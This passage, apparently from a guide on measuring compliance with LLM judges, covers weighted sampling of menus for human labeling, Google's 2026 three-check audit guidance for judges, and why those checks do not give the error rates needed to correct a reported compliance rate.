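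When violations are very rare, the evaluator can divide the passed menus again by searching for words such as "satay", "pesto" and "marzipan". People would label every menu in the small group the search finds, and a random sample of the rest. The search doesn't have to be accurate, because the weights account for how the menus were chosen for labeling.

### Google's audit guidance

In October 2026, Google published guidance on auditing judges, which Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, describes for the trade publication IT Brief. It recommends three checks:

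- **Stability.** Have the judge grade the same output several times and measure how much its scores vary.
- **Agreement with people.** Compare the judge with experts using a measure that corrects for chance.
- **Several judges.** Give each criterion to a separate judge, and have at least two different models grade the same output to reveal where they diverge.

These checks can expose a bad judge, but they don't provide the numbers needed to correct a compliance rate. A judge can give consistent verdicts that are wrong, and a chance-corrected score such as kappa doesn't show whether the reported rate is too high or too low. The evaluator can calculate both error rates from the same expert labels, and should publish the four counts used to calculate them.

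Extra verdicts add little when they share the same errors, so *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) recommends estimating how much the errors overlap. A vote has its own detection and false-fail rates, so an evaluator who replaces a single verdict with a vote has to measure these rates again against human labels.
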